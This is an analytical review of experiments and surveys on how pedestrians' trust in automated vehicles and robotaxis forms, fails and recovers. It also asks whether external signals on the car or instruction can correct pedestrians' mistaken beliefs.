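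People adjust their trust quickly when cars drive differently. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, had 30 people, nearly all of them students, walk on a treadmill while wearing a virtual-reality headset. Participants carried three numbered balls across a two-lane street, one at a time, which took six crossings and disguised the researchers' interest in how they crossed. Driverless cars approached at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), and each participant encountered three driving styles, each with and without a traffic signal.

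| Driving style | Distance at which the car reacts | Speed past a pedestrian waiting to cross | Distance from the pedestrian when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 50 m | 4 m/s | 3 m |
| Normal | 30 m | 7 m/s | 2 m |
| Aggressive | 10 m | 15.6 m/s | 1 m |

Participants noticed the differences between the driving styles, rating them 2.7, 3.4 and 4.2 out of 7 for aggressiveness. The more aggressive a participant found the driving, the less they trusted the cars (a correlation of −0.47). Participants trusted the cars more at crossings with a signal, and driving style affected their trust much less there. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that people expect an automated vehicle to obey a red light however aggressively it drives.

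The correlation probably overstates the effect of the driving, because it uses participants' own ratings of aggressiveness, and someone who distrusts a car for another reason may also rate it as aggressive. The aggressive cars also braked unrealistically hard. Stopping from 35 mph within nine metres requires a deceleration of about 13.5 metres per second squared, roughly twice what the earlier stopping calculations assumed for hard braking on a dry road.

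People also change their answers with practice when they get no feedback on whether they were right. In *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020) showed 20 students 108 still images of a driverless car on a city street, 9 or 20 metres away. In most of the images, a red or green sign on the roof gave the car's status or advised the pedestrian whether to cross. Participants pressed a key to say whether crossing was safe. The researchers discarded one person's data because of a technical fault.

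Participants agreed with the sign 75% of the time. Over the session they agreed more often and answered faster, regardless of the sign's colour, wording or format, or the car's distance. Hochman and colleagues call this a learning effect. Participants could learn what the signs meant and get used to following them, but they couldn't learn whether the signs were reliable, because the still images didn't show whether the car went on to stop.

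Participants' disagreements with the sign were mostly sensible. For 20 of the images, at least 45% of answers went against the sign. All 20 had a green sign, and in 18 of them the car was only 9 metres away. If participants' growing agreement with the sign means they became more willing to cross in front of a car that close, practice may have made them less careful.

### Learning that the cars will brake

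*Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022) describes an experiment in which people learned to disregard a warning. Eighteen participants in virtual reality had to cross a road with an endless line of automated vehicles driving at 50 km/h, no more than 40 metres apart. Every car signalled that it would not yield. The researchers told participants that the cars had an emergency braking system and that whether they stopped was random. In fact, a car braked and flashed red whenever someone stepped in front of it.

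Each participant faced this road three times, and a car had to make an emergency stop in all 54 runs. The average time on the pavement fell from 25.1 seconds in the first run to 17.9 in the third. Average trust rose from 3.28 to 3.67 on a five-point scale, and participants found the third run less mentally demanding than the first. Millard-Ball's argument predicts this kind of learning.

However, the participants had been told to reach the other side, so they had to step out sooner or later, and a 40-metre gap at 50 km/h lasts less than three seconds. They may simply have become quicker with practice, particularly as they had already done six other virtual crossings that day.

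Their growing trust is also hard to justify, because cars hit participants four times in the 54 runs, which would be an appalling rate on a real street. When Colley and colleagues asked participants what they would do in reality, eleven said they would wait and five said they would still cross. One of those who would wait said "it's my life that's at stake".

### Twenty minutes with a real robotaxi

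In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues studied pedestrians on a public road in China where commercial robotaxis operate. Thirty-three people, all but two of them under 35, walked back and forth over a zebra crossing about 15 metres long, with no traffic light, as many times as they could in 20 minutes. A Pony AI robotaxi repeatedly drove past among the buses, trucks and ordinary cars. The researchers told participants that the robotaxi was fully unmanned, but a safety driver sat in the front seat and never intervened. Participants rated their trust in automated vehicles before and after.

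Chang and colleagues report that trust rose, but the statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests. In their final model, the change over time was not significant by itself (p = 0.2), but only in combination with participants' attitudes to interacting with automated vehicles, such as how safe they would feel crossing in front of one. Each extra point on that attitude scale went with 0.69 more points of trust before the session and 0.82 after it. Participants answered the attitude questions after the session, together with the second trust questionnaire. Answers given in one sitting tend to agree with each other, and this alone could explain why attitudes and trust matched more closely after the session.

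People who reported more mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without looking, trusted the cars more, as did people who were less inclined to yield. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people gained trust because the robotaxi always responded safely to them, while polite pedestrians had fewer chances to see it do so. This is plausible and fits the point that a cautious person collects little evidence. But if the crossings had caused the difference in trust, it should have grown during the session, and the final model includes no such growth. Careless pedestrians may already have trusted the cars more when the session began.

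The experiment had no comparison group that spent 20 minutes crossing in front of ordinary cars, and it included no failures. It does show that researchers can study repeated crossings in front of a working robotaxi on a real road. Participants saw a car that was actually braked by a computer, unlike those in the Wizard of Oz studies.

Surveys can cover months of exposure, but they don't show what people believed beforehand. For *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026) asked 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents with experience of automated vehicles on the road whether they trusted the vehicles to be safe. Sixty-one percent did, compared with 13% nationally. The figure was 82% among the 376 who had ridden in a robotaxi, but 43–45% among the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who hadn't.

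People who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in one, so some of this gap must have existed before anyone did. The worries people reported are more informative. System malfunctions concerned 45% of passengers and 63% of pedestrians and cyclists, while unpredictable human behaviour concerned about 55% of every group. If passengers were just more relaxed in general, they should have worried less about both. Guirado and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with learning from the cars' performance, but it would also appear if people chose to ride because they already trusted the technology.

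In a UT Austin survey, people who had ridden in an automated vehicle were about three times as likely as others to say they would cross in front of one. A passenger can watch the car respond to many pedestrians in a single trip, which someone at the kerb can't do.

### A light that came on when the car didn't brake

None of these studies included a deliberate failure, but in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) built up people's trust in a signal and then made it fail. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each completed 50 crossings in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. An automated vehicle came round a blind corner at 30 mph towards a one-lane road 4.2 metres wide. When it yielded, it began braking 43 or 33 metres away and stopped 3 metres short of the participant.

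The car had a thick band of pulsing white light around it. According to the consent form, the car was yielding when the light was on and might or might not yield when it was off. For half of the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, one second after.

The crossings came in four blocks of 12. In each block, the car yielded six times with the light on and twice with it off, and drove past four times with it off. After the third block, and again after the fourth, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 30 mph. Participants rated risk, comprehension and trust from 1 to 10 after every crossing.

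Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that weren't yielding. In ordinary trials, the remaining 53 trusted a yielding car more and stepped out sooner when its light was on. Those who saw the light before the car braked stepped out sooner than those who saw it afterwards.

| People on the road as the car passed | Light one second before braking | Light one second after braking |
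|---|---|---|
| First failure | 10 of 28 (36%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Second failure | 0 of 28 | 5 of 25 (20%) |

In the first failure, 19 of the 53 participants were on the road as the car passed. Only four had been on the road during any of the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past without its light on, so most of the 19 must have stepped out because of the light. Most participants walked to the edge of the road and waited, and some set off as soon as the light came on. A car 38 metres away at 30 mph arrives in 2.8 seconds, while crossing 4.2 metres at a normal walking pace takes three seconds. Some people noticed in time and stepped back, but others were more than a metre into the road and the car hit them.

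People who were used to a late light should have spotted the first failure more easily than the others. In all but one of their practice crossings, the car had already been slowing for a second when the light came on, so a light on a car still doing 30 mph should have looked unusual. But they walked out just as often as the others, which suggests that the people who stepped out had stopped checking the car's motion at all.

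It isn't clear how much repetition contributed to this. Before the first failure, participants had seen the light signal correctly 18 times, plus once in practice, but they had also read that the light meant the car was yielding. No group experienced the failure on its first trial, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the instructions. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted such signals before having any experience with them.

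The difference at the second failure was the opposite of what Kaleefathullah and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that people who saw the light early had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. For them, braking normally came after the light, so they had something to wait for. When people saw the light late, the car was almost always slowing already, and they may have had less time to check. But both groups stepped out later after the first failure than before it, and the difference between them comes from only five people, so it needs another experiment before it is used to design a light.

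### How trust recovered

During the failures, average trust fell to between 1.6 and 2.4 out of 10, and average perceived risk rose to between 7.8 and 8.9. Both recovered on the next trial, though not completely. Over the following block, people who saw the light early trusted the car less than they had in the block before the failure. Trust also fell in the other group, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

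The Beta model predicts a small drop after a failure and a slow recovery. A participant who started from Beta(1, 1) and saw 19 lit cars yield would put the probability that the next one yields at 20/21, or 95%. After one failure, this would fall to 20/22, or 91%, and it would take about 20 more yields to recover. The ratings instead fell almost to the bottom of the scale and came back within one trial. Participants were probably rating each encounter just after it happened, and the failure was frightening while the next encounter wasn't. The modest loss of trust across the next block looks more like a change in a lasting belief.

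Repeated failures do more damage. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 people aged 23 to 38 with 17 aged 65 to 77. Participants watched videos of a BMW driving through a car park at 15 km/h and imagined they wanted to walk across an empty parking space. A light bar in the windscreen stayed steady when the car was driving itself and swept from side to side when it was about to yield. They first saw 18 videos in which the light matched the car's movement, then 18 in which it was wrong six times. In three of these, the car turned into the parking space without showing the yielding signal. In the other three, it showed the signal but drove straight past, which put nobody in danger.

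| Average rating | Before the videos | After 18 correct signals | After 6 wrong signals in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | not asked | 5.69 | 4.22 |
| Vigilance towards the light (0 to 100) | not asked | 87.9 | 91.1 |

People ended up trusting the light signal less than they had before seeing it in use. The signal was wrong in a third of the later videos, so the drop was reasonable. People still rated it as fairly useful and said they watched it slightly more closely, which is a good idea only if they also watch the car.

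Older participants trusted the light more overall (5.17, compared with 4.29 for the younger group), felt safer, and lowered their usefulness ratings less after the malfunctions. Hensch and colleagues see a tendency towards overreliance and suggest that older people may have had trouble remembering how often the signal failed, but the study didn't test memory, and the fall in trust did not differ significantly between the age groups. Older people may also have started with a stronger belief that vehicle lights are generally reliable. With decades of experience to weigh against six failures, they would revise that belief less even if they remembered every failure.

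Participants gave their ratings at the end of each block, so the ratings can't show whether trust dropped after the first malfunction or declined gradually. Participants also didn't have to walk in front of a car. The Leeds experiment is better evidence of what people would do when a signal fails, while the German experiment is better evidence of how people judge a signal that fails often.

### One car, one company or all of them?

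When a robotaxi fails to yield to a pedestrian who expected it to, she has to decide whether the problem is limited to that car, which may have a dirty sensor, or extends to the company's software or to automated driving as a whole.

One way to represent how a pedestrian generalizes from past encounters is to give each encounter a weight between 0 and 1, according to how relevant she thinks it is to the next car. Suppose she starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and sees nine yields and one failure, all by one company's cars. If the next car belongs to another company, these encounters might each get a weight of 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration.

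| Next car | Weight of earlier encounters | Expected to yield before the failure | Expected to yield after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company, same software | 1 | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| Another company | 0.2 | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| A car she thinks is unrelated | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

One human driver's failure to yield is weak evidence about the next driver, who may be more attentive or more polite. Robotaxis in one fleet share much of their software, so any of them can repeat the same mistake under the same conditions. Pedestrians are therefore right to generalise more readily from one Waymo to another than from one taxi driver to another. They have less reason to generalise from a Waymo to a car with different sensors and software, and no reason to assume that this year's cars have the same faults as a 2018 test vehicle.

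People seem to generalise widely from a failure. After the Uber crash in Tempe, more American drivers were afraid to ride in any self-driving vehicle. Telling driverless cars apart also takes knowledge, and some of the residents whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed had confused them with mapping vehicles. People may generalise from good experiences too. Guirado and colleagues found that Bay Area residents who had never ridden in a robotaxi still trusted automated vehicles far more than Americans in general did. They may have extended their trust in the local robotaxis to the whole technology, or they may just have been thinking of those cars when they answered.

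The failure experiments can't show whether people apply what they learn from a failure to that car alone, to the company's whole fleet or to all driverless cars, because each experiment used only one kind of car. A direct test would show people a failure by a car in one company's colours, then ask them to cross in front of the same car, another from the same fleet, and one from a competitor.

### Do trust ratings measure a mental model?

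Most of these studies measured trust, which is easier to ask about than a mental model. The two can change independently. Colley and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the cars and how well they understood what the cars would do. Trust rose over the three runs, but self-rated understanding stayed the same.

Trust also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. In the ball-carrying experiment, people who trusted the cars more crossed closer to them, spent more time jaywalking and looked at them less while crossing. But they also waited longer before crossing, which Jayaraman and colleagues hadn't expected, and walked no faster or slower than the others. The researchers suggest that a car could estimate a pedestrian's trust from her gaze and waiting time, and drive more aggressively if she seems to trust it too much. This would be risky, because a pedestrian who waits a long time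 without looking at the car may trust it or may just be reading her phone.

A single trust rating also doesn't show which beliefs produced it. Suppose two pedestrians both expect a robotaxi to stop 89% of the time. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that it has detected her and a 99% chance that it will stop if it has. Beth thinks these chances are 99% and 90%, respectively. They might give the same trust rating, and if the car drives past them without stopping, both ratings might fall by the same amount.

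Ana and Beth both expected cars to fail to yield 10.9% of the time, but they should draw opposite conclusions about why the car didn't yield. This assumes that a car always drives on if it hasn't detected a pedestrian. Ana expected to go undetected 10% of the time, so she should be about 92% sure (10 / 10.9) that the car didn't detect her. Beth expected to go undetected only 1% of the time, so she should be about 91% sure (9.9 / 10.9) that the car detected her and drove on anyway. Ana may start wearing brighter clothes, while Beth may stop expecting robotaxis to yield at that crossing.

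A researcher could find out which belief has changed by asking both women to predict what the same car would do in new circumstances. If Ana thinks darkness makes detection harder, she should expect more failures at night than at noon, though she may well be wrong if the car has lidar. Beth should expect about the same number at both times.

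## Can signals on the car or instruction correct wrong beliefs?

An external interface can correct a pedestrian's wrong belief only if it gives information about what the pedestrian is wrong about. For example, a light that means "pedestrian detected" could settle a pedestrian's doubt about whether a robotaxi has detected her, but not about whether it will stop.

### What information can a signal give?

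In a laboratory study described by the U.S. Department of Transportation, 30 people watched videos of a car with six different displays: a beacon, a light bar, a pair of eyes meaning "I see you", text about yielding, the WALK and DON'T WALK symbols from American crossings, and flashing headlights.

| Information | Example | Belief it addresses | What the pedestrian still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
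| A computer is driving | Beacon | Who is in control | Whether the car has detected her or will yield |
| The car has detected someone | Pair of eyes | What the car detects | Whether she is that person, and whether it will stop |
| What the car will do next | "Braking" | When it brakes and whom it yields to | How long it will wait, and what other vehicles will do |
| What the pedestrian should do | "Walk" | None directly, because it replaces her own prediction | Whether the advice takes account of the next lane |

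None of these signals shows how far the sensors reach. A detection light could teach pedestrians this if it came on when the software detected them. A pedestrian who saw it come on at 80 metres every night would learn that cars can detect her from that distance in the dark. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* reviews an experiment in which a detection light came on when the car was 50 metres from the pedestrian. Someone who learned from that light would conclude that cars detect people only within 50 metres, far short of the ranges that robotaxi companies state.

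The same experiment compared signals for detection with signals for yielding. A lit bar or a drawing of an eye meant that the car had detected the pedestrian. A sweeping bar or an animated walking figure meant that it was yielding. With all four designs, people set off sooner after the car stopped than they did without a display, even though they reported that only the moving designs conveyed their message. Both detection signals were static, so people may find detection harder to understand from a light, or they may just overlook still images.

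Most signals also don't show how long a stopped car will wait, so a slow walker has to guess. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier, 2023) describes displays that count down before the car sets off, which would help. Advice such as "walk" is more controversial. Habibovic and colleagues recommend against it because a car may tell someone to cross when it hasn't detected another hazard.

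### Twenty crossings in a car park

A 2021 experiment by Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe tested whether an explanation can supply information that a signal leaves out. In an underground car park in Japan, 32 people aged 23 to 68 each walked across a lane 20 times, five times in each of four conditions. In the first, a man in the driver's seat appeared to stop the car and waved them across. In the second, the driver's seat was empty and the car just stopped. In the third, the seat was also empty, but once the car had stopped, a display behind the windscreen showed the Japanese word *ugokimasen* (roughly "not moving"). After the participant had crossed, the word blinked twice and went out, and the car drove off.

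Before the fourth condition, the researchers explained the display in a document, demonstrated it and answered questions until they were satisfied that the participant understood. The wording needed explaining because, as Liu and colleagues point out, someone who reads "not moving" on a stationary car may think it has broken down. They had avoided "you go first" so that the car wouldn't give orders, partly because of liability.

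| Share of trials | Driver who waves | Empty seat, no display | Empty seat, display | Empty seat, display, after instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed that the car's intention was easy to understand | 59.4% | 22.5% | 54.4% | 66.3% |
| Strongly agreed that its behaviour was easy to predict | 56.3% | 18.1% | 42.5% | 60.6% |
| Strongly agreed that they trusted the car | 60.0% | 21.3% | 39.4% | 50.0% |
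| Agreed or strongly agreed that they hesitated | 18.8% | 45.6% | 18.8% | 9.4% |

The display alone brought hesitation back to where it had been with a waving driver. Trust recovered less.

Removing the driver seems to have increased people's uncertainty more than their fear. They called the car's behaviour dangerous in about 16% of trials with the driver and 14% with the empty seat and no display, but undecided answers rose from 6% to 31%.

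Every participant went through the conditions in the same order, with the instruction last. By then they had crossed in front of the car 15 times, and it had waited every time. They might have found its behaviour easier to predict on the next five crossings even if nobody had explained anything. A second group that made those five crossings without the explanation would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

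Practice can't explain why the ratings fell between the first condition and the second, but removing the driver also removed his wave. People might have been nearly as unsure with a driver who stopped and stared straight ahead as they were with an empty seat.

The car never went faster than 8 km/h and averaged about 4 km/h, slower than a normal walking pace. With a half-second delay and hard braking on a dry road, a car stops in about 1.5 metres from 8 km/h, compared with 12 metres from 36 km/h. The word also appeared only after the car had stopped, so it couldn't help anyone judge whether an approaching car would stop. People learned from the explanation how a stationary car would behave, including that it would blink before it moved. They also learned that the word appeared when the car had detected them, but not from how far away it could detect them. The ratings measure whether prediction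 felt easy, not whether anyone's predictions were right.

### The same people on video

Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, reanalysed the experiment by comparing each person's ratings across the four conditions. After the instruction, people found the car significantly easier to understand and predict, with the clearest gain in prediction. They also felt less danger and more relief, but their trust and hesitation didn't change significantly.

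They also measured walking speeds from the videos. From one second before the car stopped until three seconds after, people walked about 5% more slowly after the instruction than before it. The degrees of freedom in the test imply that it covered only 16 people. Liu and Hirayama suggest that participants felt relaxed because they knew the car would stay stopped, and that they didn't feel they were delaying anyone because no driver was waiting.

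Walking speeds also varied less after the instruction. Liu and Hirayama take this as a sign that people with a correct mental model behave the same way each time. At the moment the car stopped, the standard deviation was 129 pixels per second with the waving driver, 124 with the empty seat, 121 with the display and 106 after the instruction. People did the conditions in that order, and the standard deviation fell at every step, even when the driver disappeared and people understood the car less well. Practice would produce that pattern, but the last drop is by far the largest, so the explanation may also have reduced the variation.

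### Is it stopping for me or for the traffic?

In the car park, the car was always waiting for the participant. On a street, a car may be slowing for a queue of traffic, and a pedestrian who sees a light come on as it brakes can easily think the light is meant for her. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) created this situation in virtual reality at the University of Leeds.

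Thirty people aged 20 to 36 stood beside a one-lane road. Two cars waited at a red light 34 metres to their left. Two more cars approached from the right at 30 mph, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them. The first always drove past and joined the queue. The second began to brake 40 metres away. In 80% of trials it stopped three metres short of the participant, and in the rest it braked more gently and carried on to the queue.

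The car that was going to yield braked at 2.43 metres per second squared, and the car heading for the queue braked at 1.52. When braking began, tau-dot was therefore about −0.46 for the yielding car and −0.66 for the other. Braking is sufficient to stop in time only if tau-dot is at least −0.5, and the car heading for the queue was still doing about 17 mph when it reached the crossing point.

In a third of the trials, the car gave no signal. In another third, a cyan band around the windscreen pulsed slowly, a signal new to participants. In the rest, the headlights flashed three times, which people in Britain commonly read as "go ahead", although the Highway Code doesn't allow drivers to flash them for that. Each signal started whenever the car braked, for any reason, and the researchers didn't explain either one.

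| Share of trials in which people crossed | No signal | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car slowing for traffic, all crossings | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Car slowing for traffic, started with the car 6–39 m away | 11% | 7% | 17% |
| Car yielding, started with the car 6–39 m away | 21% | 21% | 34% |

When the second car didn't yield, most crossings in front of it began as soon as the first car had passed. Those people were using the gap between the cars and didn't need the second one to stop. The later crossings are more informative because by then people had seen the second car slowing and had to decide what that meant. They crossed about twice as often when it was yielding, so they could partly tell from its motion whether it would yield. Flashing headlights made them more willing to cross whether or not the car was yielding.

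Cars hit participants 14 times, and 11 of those collisions happened with flashing headlights. Participants were hit in 6% of the trials in which the car flashed its headlights and didn't yield, compared with less than 1% for the other two conditions together. Only five people were involved in the 14 collisions, so the exact rates mean little. Lee and colleagues had already excluded one participant who was hit in 17 of 18 trials in which the car flashed its headlights and didn't yield. Thirteen of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks, and participants seem to have grown warier of the headlights during the session.

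The headlights worked because people already had a belief about what flashing means. They had no such belief about the light band, and it had almost no effect, good or bad. Explaining the band would give them one, but they could then be misled by the band, as they could by the headlights. This happened when Kaleefathullah and colleagues told participants what a light band meant and then switched it on while the car kept going. Instruction can make people trust a signal they would otherwise ignore, but this helps only if the signal is nearly always right.

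A well-designed car would flash its headlights only when yielding to a pedestrian, not when joining a queue. Even then, a second pedestrian further along the kerb could think the signal was meant for her.

### Several cars, several signals

On a wide street, a pedestrian has to combine signals from different cars. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* tested 45 people aged 20 to 28 on a virtual four-lane street where the cars displayed advice ("Walk", "Stop"), their own state ("Braking", "Driving") or nothing. The signals misled people mainly when a car in another lane was yielding and the one they had to deal with wasn't. Advice misled them more often than vehicle states did, probably because "Walk" seems to apply to the whole road, while "Braking" describes only one car.

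But the vehicle states also held people's gaze for longer, spread their attention over more of the cars in the other lane, and increased their mental load. Thirty-five of the 45 participants worked or did research in transport, so other pedestrians may find several signals even harder to sort out.

Wilbrink and Oehl, in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, got more encouraging results at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In virtual reality, forty people stood at the edge of a shared space, a street without marked crossings where drivers and pedestrians have equal rights. An automated car approached from each side at 20 km/h, and both, one or neither yielded. The cars had either no display or a light band that pulsed when they yielded. In two further conditions, simulated smart glasses drew each car's path on the road and a white line where it would stop, with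 or without the light band.

When both cars yielded, people set off 13.9 seconds into the trial without a signal, 12.7 seconds with the band and 11.5 seconds with the glasses. Judging by their speed and braking, the cars stopped at about 12.7 seconds. So people without a signal set off about a second after the cars stopped, people with the band as they stopped, and people with the glasses about a second before, when the cars had slowed to less than walking pace. The signals saved a little time, when the cars were so slow that a mistake would have done fairly little harm.

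The band reduced mental workload only when both cars yielded. If one or both drove on, people found the task about as demanding as with no signal, but the glasses still made it easier. The glasses can show each wearer only the cars that matter to her, which a light on a roof can't do. But few people own such glasses, and Wilbrink and Oehl don't want safety to depend on them. The researchers had explained every signal beforehand, and no signal was ever wrong, so the experiment shows how well people can use signals they understand and can rely on.

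A display on the car can show only how risky it would be to cross, without showing what the car is going to do. *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025) tested this with 24 people, who watched videos of a line of vehicles and chose gaps to cross in. The displays showed the risk as low, medium or high, based on the vehicle's time to arrival. With all three levels, people turned down more short gaps and accepted more long ones than with most of the simpler versions. A display that showed only low risk worked about as well as the three-level one.

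People's situation awareness, measured by a questionnaire, did not differ between the versions. People chose safer gaps without feeling that they understood the traffic any better. That may be enough to help them cross safely, but it isn't the same as correcting a belief, and they would have no better understanding to rely on when they met a car without a display. The rating also can't account for how fast a pedestrian moves. Four seconds is plenty for someone who can run across one lane, but not for someone with a walking frame.

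### What do robotaxis display now?

According to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018), Ford was trying a blinking screen above the windscreen, Drive.ai had text panels on the sides of its vans, and Uber was exploring lights, sounds and projections. The industry had no common standard, and Waymo's cars had no special signals.

Waymo has since started using the LED dome on the roof. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two messages. Shifting grey and white rectangles mean the car is yielding to pedestrians, and a yellow pedestrian symbol means somebody is crossing. Waymo (2023) adds a symbol for a passenger who is getting out.

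The experiments suggest two problems with these designs. Grey and white rectangles don't look like any existing traffic signal, so pedestrians who haven't read about them may ignore them, as Lee and colleagues' participants ignored the cyan band. The yellow figure is familiar, which may be worse, because a person on the opposite kerb could read it as an invitation to cross when it means that somebody else is crossing.

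How well pedestrians understand the dome is unclear. Waymo (2024) calls the dome's symbols easy to interpret, but this is the company's own description, not a test result. The user studies Waymo described in 2023 covered alerts for passengers, which stop them from opening a door in front of a cyclist. Ben Fisher noticed the yielding signal in San Francisco and still stepped between the Waymo and his daughter.

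Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) report in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* that Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show a car is driving itself, and that most publicly documented automated vehicles in China seem to have no dedicated signals. A pedestrian who has learned what Waymo's rectangles mean therefore can't apply that knowledge to a Mercedes, whose turquoise lights don't show whether it will yield, or to many Chinese robotaxis.

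### Is clear braking enough?

Tran and colleagues analysed 620 publications on external interfaces and found that researchers still disagree about whether cars need them. Experiments in virtual reality tend to find clear benefits, while those with physical prototypes or hidden drivers give more mixed results. Tran and colleagues decided against combining the studies in a meta-analysis because they differed too much in what they measured and how they measured it.

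In surveys, people strongly favour signals. For *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) asked 153 people online how they would cross at a zebra crossing in front of a fully automated car. The car first had no display, then one that combined text, a walking figure, a speedometer, a label and a loudspeaker. With the display, 80% said they felt safer, and 84% found the car's intention easier to understand. The share who would wait for the car to stop and then cross in front of it fell from 41% to 30%.

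Only one person said they would cross in front of the car as soon as they saw it when it had no display, but 13 said they would when it had one. This is worrying because the presence of a display is no evidence that the car has detected anyone. Everybody answered the version without a display first and then read what the display was for, which may have suggested the answer the researchers hoped for.

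Bonneviot and colleagues found a similar side effect in an online survey of 731 people. They tested LED bands, a cartoon driver on the windscreen and a row of connected poles along the road. Average trust was 3.4 out of 6 for a car without a display and between 3.9 and 4.1 for the three designs. But the LED bands and the cartoon driver also made people slightly more willing to cross where there was no pedestrian crossing.

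In another scenario, a second car overtook the stopped one and the displays flashed a danger warning. Average willingness to cross was still between 3.4 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Bonneviot and colleagues conclude that people would on average cross despite the warning, but this overstates the result, because the middle of the scale is 3.5. The same people agreed that the warning let them know whether to cross (4.6), so some may have misread the question about willingness. Even so, the average is far too high for a situation in which nobody should cross.

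One reason to rely on braking is that pedestrians already use it. Another is that a yielding light can stay on while a car speeds up, whereas a car braking hard enough to stop is already yielding. Wilbrink and Oehl object that automated vehicles tend to brake later and more smoothly than people do, which makes their motion harder to read. This is at least as much a reason to change how they brake, as Tian and colleagues recommended, as it is a reason to add lights. Earlier braking would help everyone who can see the car, without requiring them to learn anything.

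A reliable signal could still add to what a pedestrian learns from watching whether a car slows down. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all approaching cars yield. Of the cars that yield, 99% visibly slow down and 99% display a yielding signal. Of those that don't, 5% slow down for another reason and one in 1,000 displays the signal by mistake.

| What the pedestrian goes by | Odds that the car is yielding | Probability |
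|---|---|---|
| The car is slowing | 20 to 1 | 95.2% |
| The signal is on | 990 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Both, if mistakes have separate causes | 19,602 to 1 | 99.995% |
| Both, if false signals occur only when the car is slowing | 980 to 1 | 99.9% |

If false signals are unrelated to whether the car is slowing for something else, a pedestrian who checks the car's motion as well as the signal is about 20 times less likely to be wrong. But checking the motion doesn't help if false signals appear only when the car slows for something else. Lee and colleagues' experiment was an extreme case of this, because the braking that looked like yielding also turned on the lights. A company that wants a useful signal should therefore tie it to the decision to yield to a particular person, not to the brakes.

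A signal may be most useful on a car that has already stopped. A stationary car gives no cues from its movement about when it will leave, so fewer cues compete with the signal, and a pedestrian a few metres away can see it clearly. Liu and colleagues' display and Bonneviot and colleagues' countdown both operate while the car is stopped. A mistake can still injure someone, but a car that is pulling away is slow and needs little distance to stop. On a car approaching at 30 mph, a signal saves the pedestrian only a second or so of waiting, and a mistake could be fatal.

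### Who would get the explanation?

Liu and Hirayama suggest that manufacturers explain their signals in television adverts, which could also cover how far the sensors reach. Their participants had much more help than an advert gives, with a document, a demonstration and someone to answer their questions. They used this information within minutes of receiving it. The experiment can't show whether people would remember it a month later, or whether someone half watching an advert would take it in.

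An advert would also have to explain a particular company's signals. Without a standard, a pedestrian in a city with three robotaxi fleets may have to learn three sets of signals and recognise each fleet to know which set applies. A common set would make instruction far more practical, because schools and driving tests could teach it as they teach traffic lights.

Children would need such teaching most, but we can learn little about them from these experiments. The youngest participant was 23 in Liu and colleagues' study and 20 in the studies by Lee and colleagues and by Wilbrink and Oehl. Children who can't read can't use a text display, and neither can tourists who don't know the language. Bonneviot and colleagues note that children need signals that refer to something they already know. A walking figure or a flash of the headlights would meet that requirement, but when a signal is wrong,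 people follow it most readily if it is familiar.

People with impaired vision can't use lights or symbols, or watch a car brake. Marcus and colleagues' participants ranked the loudspeaker as the least necessary display feature, yet their written comments repeatedly called it important for people who can't see well. Most of them were presumably ranking the features for their own use, so the ranking is a poor guide to what a car should have. However, sound makes it harder to tell whom a message is for, because everyone nearby hears it and several cars may be announcing different things.

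Bonneviot and colleagues' connected poles would avoid some of these problems. They have loudspeakers and traffic lights with a countdown, detect pedestrians and vehicles, and give the same signals whichever company's car is approaching. Respondents most often ranked them as the safest of the three designs. But with a pole every five metres, a city would need 200 per kilometre on one side of a street, so they are more plausible outside a school or a station than along every road.

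Instruction can cover more than signals. A school could teach children that a robotaxi can detect them in the dark but not behind a parked van, and that a car which stops for people already in the road may not stop for someone waiting at the kerb. No light on the car addresses those beliefs. Liu and Hirayama's explanation covered only the display, so their results don't show whether such lessons would change what pedestrians do.
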